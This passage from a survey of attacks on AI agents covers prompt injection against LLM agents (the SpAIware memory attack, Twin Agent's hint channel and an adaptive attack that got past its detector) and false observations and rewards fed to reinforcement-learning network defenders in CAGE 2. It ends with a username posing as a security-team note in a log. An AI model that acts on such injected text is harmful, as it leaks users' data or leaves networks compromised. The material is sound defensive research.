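Asking the user for approval keeps the email tool available, but the user has to approve the exact message. If the user approves only the use of the tool, an injected action can send private data and use up the approval, so the user's own reply is blocked. Approving the exact text prevents this, although an attacker who can time the agent's replies may still learn whether a private value matches the approved text.

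Agents also need to treat their long-term memory as untrusted. In SpAIware, a real attack on ChatGPT, a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction to memory. Later conversations loaded the instruction automatically, and ChatGPT then leaked what the user wrote. Dongol's model blocks the attack if the agent follows this rule and loses the relevant tools when it loads its memory.

The main theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that secrets don't affect when the model follows an injection. It covers only leaks, so it wouldn't rule out an injection that deletes a file. It also doesn't apply to agents that choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, as many software-repair agents do.

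### Letting only a short hint through

Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent for tasks that an agent can't plan in advance. It splits the work between an Explore Agent, which reads everything but cannot take privileged actions, and a Safe Agent, which takes those actions but never reads untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test. A detector blocks hints that look like injections.

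Suppose a stranger reports that a program crashes on empty files. The Explore Agent can pass this on to the Safe Agent, which can then inspect and repair the code without reading the report. The design relies on the observations that leading models usually resist short injections and that a short hint often contains enough information for the next step.

The table shows the results against attacks that were not designed for Twin Agent. In the software-repair tests, the attack was in the bug report. "No messages" means that the model with the tools received nothing from the model that read the report.

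| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Separated, no messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
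| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

Twin Agent was about as useful as the undefended agents overall, but it completed only 66.7% of AgentDojo's messaging tasks, compared with 90.5% for the undefended agent. It also cost about twice as much to run on software repair.

Hu and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack on the software-repair agent. They used an automated search to write persuasive hints and planted text telling the Explore Agent to copy them, which it did every time. Malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11, or 4.7% of all tasks. When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never succeeded, so the defense's failures seem largely random.

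Random failures still add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker who filed 15 bug reports would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Allowing longer hints makes the agent more useful but also gives the attacker more room to work with. Twin Agent has no formal guarantee, and a stronger attack might do better.

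The software-repair tests also checked for only two harmful actions, adding a specified file and deleting one. A false hint could instead send the Safe Agent to the wrong part of the program or suggest a poor repair, and such a hint would look much like an honest mistake in a bug report. The Safe Agent can check some hints against the code, but it may not be able to check a claim about how the program should behave.

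## How exposed is a learning agent that defends a computer network?

A learning agent that defends a network is very exposed to false observations, because the intruder may control the machines that report to it. In one simulated network, two false readings per step cut the number of machines the agent saved from about 20 to fewer than five. False rewards did much less harm in the same experiments, but the reward attack was fairly crude.

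### The task in CAGE 2

Researchers often test such agents on the second CAGE Challenge, or CAGE 2, which runs in a simulator called CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a factory network of 13 machines in three sections, or subnets. The first subnet has five user computers. The second has the defender's own machine and three servers that support the user computers. The third has three more computers and the operational server, which the factory needs to keep running.

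The intruder starts with full control of one user computer, and the defender can never remove it from there. To capture another machine, the intruder has to find it, scan it, exploit a weakness to get limited access, and then turn that into full control. Once it fully controls the operational server, it can disrupt the factory.

The defender receives 52 ones and zeros, four for each machine, which describe suspicious activity and how badly the machine seems to be compromised. At each step it picks one of 145 actions. It can monitor the network, analyse a machine, set up a decoy, remove malicious programs from a machine, restore a machine to a clean state, or do nothing. The reward consists only of penalties:

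reward = −0.1(H − 1) − S − B − 10I

H and S are the numbers of ordinary computers and servers that the intruder fully controls. B is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and I is 1 if the intruder disrupts the operational server. The best possible reward is 0. If the intruder controls three computers and one server while the defender restores a machine, the reward is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. If the intruder also disrupts the operational server in that step, the reward is −12.2.

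The defender can remove malicious programs without penalty, but this works only before the intruder has full control of the machine. After that, the defender has to restore the machine, which carries a penalty of 1. A false "clean" reading that lasts a step or two can therefore make the defender miss its chance to repair the machine without a penalty.

Over 100 steps, one of the best agents in the CAGE challenge scored about −14 against B-line, an attacker that heads straight for the operational server, and about −17 against Meander, which captures one subnet at a time. A defender that acted at random scored −727 against B-line and −566 against Meander, according to *Beyond CAGE* (2022). Both attackers follow fixed rules, and neither falsifies the defender's observations.

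### An opponent inside the environment

In the games and robot tasks, the attacker was usually outside the task and altered the agent's input. In network defence, the intruder is part of the environment. As it captures more machines, it can gain more influence over what the agent observes, because those machines may report to the agent.

Each reading is 0 or 1, so the natural limit on an attacker is the number of machines whose readings they can falsify, rather than a bound ε on the size of each change. Training the policy to respond similarly to similar observations is a risky defence, because a single bit may be the only sign that the operational server is compromised.

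CybORG calculates the reward from the true state of the network, so a false reading cannot corrupt it directly. On a live network, nobody knows the true state, so a defender that kept learning would probably have to calculate its reward from the same reports it observes. With the CAGE 2 formula, an intruder who hid its control of one server for 20 steps would raise the total recorded reward by 20. The defender would learn that whatever it did during those steps had worked well.

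*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from a workshop of 25 experts. The experts criticised "magic" observations, such as a bit showing whether a machine is compromised, because real monitoring tools can't reliably produce them. They also warned that irrelevant inputs may give attackers more to exploit. An early simulator called FARLAND included attackers who manipulate the defender's observations, but CAGE 2 became a standard test without including such attackers.

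Even when no one tampered with them, the observations in CAGE 2 were sometimes wrong. *CybORG++* (2024), which presents a corrected version of the simulator, reports that bugs in the original hid some intrusions from the defender. Agents trained in the original may therefore have learned to cope with blind spots that a real network doesn't have.

### False rewards delayed learning, false readings ruined it

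Han and colleagues tested both attacks in 2018 on their 32-node network. Without an attack, a defender trained with a variant of DQN saved 21 nodes, and one trained with A3C saved 20.

In the reward attack, the attacker flipped the sign of up to 5% of the DQN defender's rewards, choosing those that would most increase its training error. This delayed training, sometimes considerably, but the defender still learned the best actions. The reward channel may still be vulnerable, because increasing the training error is a different goal from making a bad policy look good. An attacker who consistently lowered the rewards for the right actions might be much more effective.

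In the observation attack, the attacker reported one captured node as clean and one clean node as captured at each step, choosing the pair that most discouraged the defender's preferred action. Under this attack, the DQN defender saved an average of 3.3 nodes and the A3C defender 4.9.

An attacker is unlikely to control the reports from every node, so Han and colleagues also tested an attack that could falsify the reports from only four particular nodes. The defenders still saved fewer than half as many nodes as they did without an attack. Attackers who had no access to the defender's model and used a stand-in model did only slightly less harm. Falsifying reports during only the first three steps of each training run weakened the attack but did not stop it.

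The defender both acted on the false readings and learned from them, so these results don't show how much of the damage each caused.

In 2019, Han and colleagues moved their tests to the 100-node network, where the attacker could see either 34 or 51 nodes. Without an attack, the best policies saved 92 nodes when the attacker could see 34, and 82 when it could see 51. Attacks generally did more harm when the attacker saw 51 nodes, because its stand-in for the defender was then closer to the real one. Under the strongest attack, which could hide up to two captured nodes and raise up to two false alarms per step, the defender lost the critical server in almost every run.

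These are early results on small networks with a simplified intruder, which has to capture every node on its path. Without tampering, the defender's detection system found 90% of captured nodes. Detection rates down to about 75% reportedly made little difference, which suggests that ordinary missed detections are much less harmful than those an attacker chooses.

### The inversion defence

Han and colleagues also proposed a way to undo such attacks. The attacker looks for false readings that make the defender's preferred action look as bad as possible, so the defence looks for corrections that make it look as good as possible. It processes each record before training:

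1. It flips the reading for each node in turn and calculates how the value of the preferred action changes.
2. It selects the flips that raise this value most, up to the number of false readings it assumes the attacker can add.
3. It trains on the corrected record, either alone or together with the original.

Against the strongest attack, the defence cut the share of runs in which the defender lost the critical server from almost 100% to less than 30% on average. It helped even when it assumed too few or too many false readings. Without an attack, the defender usually still learned the best actions, though in some runs it saved one node fewer.

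The defence makes training much slower because it has to check every node. More seriously, it favours readings that support the action the agent already prefers, so a true warning that should change the agent's plan may look just like a false reading. The tests did not include an adaptive attacker, who might choose readings that the defence would "correct" in the wrong direction.

### Attackers that learn to beat the defender

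Published attacks on newer network defenders seem rare. One is the 2024 backdoor attack Q-Incept, which worked on agents in a simulated network-defence task and in games.

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train intruders against two strong CAGE 2 defenders, CardiffUni and KEEP. CardiffUni, which won the challenge, has separate policies for B-line and Meander and a rule for choosing between them. KEEP is newer and represents the network as a graph.

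Some of the intruders could also flood machines with traffic or use stealthy exploits, which the defender detects only 10% of the time instead of 95%. Stealth has a similar effect to hiding captured machines, because the defender sees a clean network while the intruder advances. It isn't strictly an observation attack, though, because the intruder doesn't alter any report.

The table shows the share of steps on which the intruder disrupted the operational server.

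| Defender | Fixed attackers | Trained, original actions | Trained, flooding | Trained, stealth | Trained, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | 0% | 66% | 61% | 72% | 67% |
| KEEP | 0% | 0% | 43% | 71% | 63% |
| KEEP, retrained | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

CardiffUni failed even against an intruder with no new actions. It had learned to beat two particular attackers, and its perfect record against them was little evidence of how it would do against a third. KEEP resisted the trained intruder until the intruder gained new actions. When the intruder had both new actions, KEEP scored −894, compared with about −15 against B-line. If each run lasted 100 steps, disruption of the operational server accounts for about 630 of the 894 points lost.

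Retraining KEEP against the learned intruders worked well, with little loss of performance. In the setting with both new actions, its score against B-line fell only from −14.9 to −21.2. However, the researchers tested the retrained defender against the intruders it had trained with. A new intruder trained against the retrained defender might find other weaknesses, as the first ones did.

### What the reward teaches a defender

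CAGE 2's reward is dense, meaning it gives the agent feedback at almost every step. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared it with sparse rewards, which give feedback only in a few situations. Their "sparse positive" reward in CAGE 2 is +1 when the intruder is still in the user subnet and the defender has lost no further machines. Their "sparse negative" reward is −1 when the intruder disrupts the operational server.

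They counted captured machines directly, including any the defender recovered before the step ended. Most simulators don't count these brief captures. The table shows results for agents trained with PPO against B-line in a faster version of CAGE 2. The last three columns are averages per 100-step run.

| Reward | Captured machines, average | Captured machines, worst 5% of cases | Disruptions | Full-control counts, operational server | Full-control counts, other servers |
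|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.31 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 11.55 | 2.25 |
| Both sparse rewards | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 3.94 | 2.72 |
| Standard dense reward | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 8.12 | 21.80 |

The agent trained on the sparse positive reward mostly confined the intruder to the user computers. It also restored machines less often than the standard agent, although its reward didn't penalize restoring them. The sparse negative reward worked badly because a defender incurs the penalty less often as it improves, which leaves it little to learn from.

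Bates and colleagues recommend sparse positive rewards and describe the resulting policies as lower-risk. That fits their results in a simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, where agents given both sparse rewards lost an average of 2.00 nodes and those given dense rewards lost more than six. The CAGE 2 results are more mixed. The standard agent did better in the worst cases, and its operational server was disrupted about a ninth as often as under the sparse positive reward. A factory that cared mainly about avoiding disruption might reasonably prefer the standard agent.

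The same study found that a defender's performance depends heavily on the order of moves. In Yawning Titan, agents given both sparse rewards lost an average of 0.90 nodes when the intruder always moved first and 4.50 when the order was random. Real intruders don't take turns with defenders, so testing with a fixed order probably makes a defender look safer than it is.

Nobody tampered with the rewards in this study, so it is evidence about design errors, not deliberate attacks. Under attack, sparse rewards could be better or worse than dense ones, depending on what the attacker wants. An intruder that holds five machines would have to hide all five to give the defender a false +1, whereas hiding even one would improve a dense reward. But a single false alarm would cancel a +1 that the defender deserved.

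A reward can also leave out something the owner cares about. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) added database, login and web servers to CAGE 2 but excluded them from the reward. They then mixed the trained policy with a second one that protects these servers. For example, if the trained policy restores the database with probability 10% and the second policy does so with probability 80%, giving the second policy a weight of 0.3 raises the probability to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%.

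This avoids retraining, and the owner can change the weight during an incident. In the adaptive version, the choice of policy depends on what the agent observes, so an intruder who falsified those observations might also influence which priorities the defender follows.

### Adding rules and an alarm

A hybrid defender combines learned policies with fixed rules. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) built one around a behaviour tree, a set of checks and actions that the program works through in a fixed order. They added an alarm for situations unlike those in training.

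For each type of attacker, the alarm stores about a million steps, each consisting of an observation, the defender's action and the next observation. If the network changes in a way that never occurred in these records, the defender restores the affected machine. When the intruder switched from Meander's strategy to B-line's, the alarm went off at the next step. The defender restored the machine and then switched to the policy for B-line.

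With no switch, the alarm went off in 15 of 1,000 runs against Meander and one of 1,000 against B-line. With a slightly stricter threshold that also rejected very rare changes, it went off in all 1,000 runs against Meander and 782 of 1,000 against B-line. So in practice, the designers had to accept any change that had occurred even once in training.

An intruder could probably exploit this by keeping to familiar patterns, which never trigger the alarm, or by sending strange readings to make the defender restore healthy machines. At one unnecessary restoration per step, the defender would lose up to 100 points over 100 steps and interrupt real users' work. The researchers tested changes of strategy but not falsified readings.

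A later version tries to work out what the intruder has just done. Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, train one network to summarise the intruder's hidden action from two consecutive observations and the defender's own action. A second network predicts the later observation from that summary, which forces the summary to be informative. Other networks learn to produce such summaries and translate them into named actions, such as an exploit against a particular server.

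The method's reported accuracy in simulation is high. Its translation step needs training examples labelled with the intruder's true actions, which the simulator can supply but a live network can't. The method also infers everything about the intruder from the defender's observations, so a false reading could cause it to misidentify the attack. A useful rule or alarm would need at least one source that the intruder can't write to, such as traffic records from a separate network device.

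### A defender that reads logs

A language-model defender reads alerts and logs as text and calls tools to investigate or isolate machines. Logs contain a lot of text that outsiders choose, including user names, file names and web addresses. Systems often record failed login attempts, so an intruder may be able to add text to a log without taking over any machine.

Suppose an intruder tries to log in with a user name that reads like a note from the security team, saying they have already checked this machine. The log accurately records the name, but the model might treat it as a statement from a colleague and close the alert. This is the same kind of prompt injection that affects agents reading web pages or email.

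There seems to be little direct experimental evidence on learning agents that defend networks. The closest results come from the command-line agents, where planted text influenced the agent in about a fifth of runs. A defender may do better if its developer trains it to expect hostile text, or worse because its main job is to read text from compromised machines.

Unlike a neural policy with a fixed input, a language model can also check a log entry that looks odd against another source before acting. This helps only if the intruder can't write to the second source and the planted text doesn't lead the model to skip the check.

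### Comparing the two defenders

Suppose a company could choose between two defenders for the same network. The neural defender receives node readings and keeps learning while it works, as in the experiments by Han and colleagues. The language-model defender reads logs and saves notes between incidents. The table shows the basis for each judgement.

| Question | Neural defender | Language-model defender |
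|---|---|---|
| Who can write to its inputs? | An intruder who controls a reporting machine or the detection system. **Reasoning:** the experiments assumed this access. | Anyone whose activity appears in a log, possibly without capturing a machine. **Reasoning.** |
| How sensitive is it? | Very sensitive. Two false readings per step cut the nodes saved from 21 to 3.3. **Experiment**, in simulation. | It probably depends on the model. Planted text influenced 3.2% to 41.9% of runs by command-line agents. **Experiment** on other agents, **reasoning** for defenders. |
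| How long does an alteration last? | Until someone retrains it on clean data, if it has learned from false readings. **Reasoning:** the experiments did not measure recovery. | Usually for one session, but a false note lasts until someone deletes it. **Reasoning.** |
| How much authority does it have? | One action per step from a fixed list of 68. **Reasoning** from the design. | Whatever its tools allow, which may include running commands on many machines. **Reasoning.** |

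Only the claim about the neural defender's sensitivity comes from a direct experiment, done in 2018, so the evidence is too limited to say which defender is safer overall. The neural defender looks harder to reach but fragile once an intruder controls its readings, while far more people can get text into the language model's input.

The company could remove some of these differences. Freezing the neural policy would stop false readings from having a lasting effect on it, but the policy would need supervised retraining to keep up with new intruders. Giving the language model the same 68 actions, one per step, would limit its authority to that of the neural defender. Something the language model read in a log could still lead it to isolate the wrong machine or leave a captured one connected.
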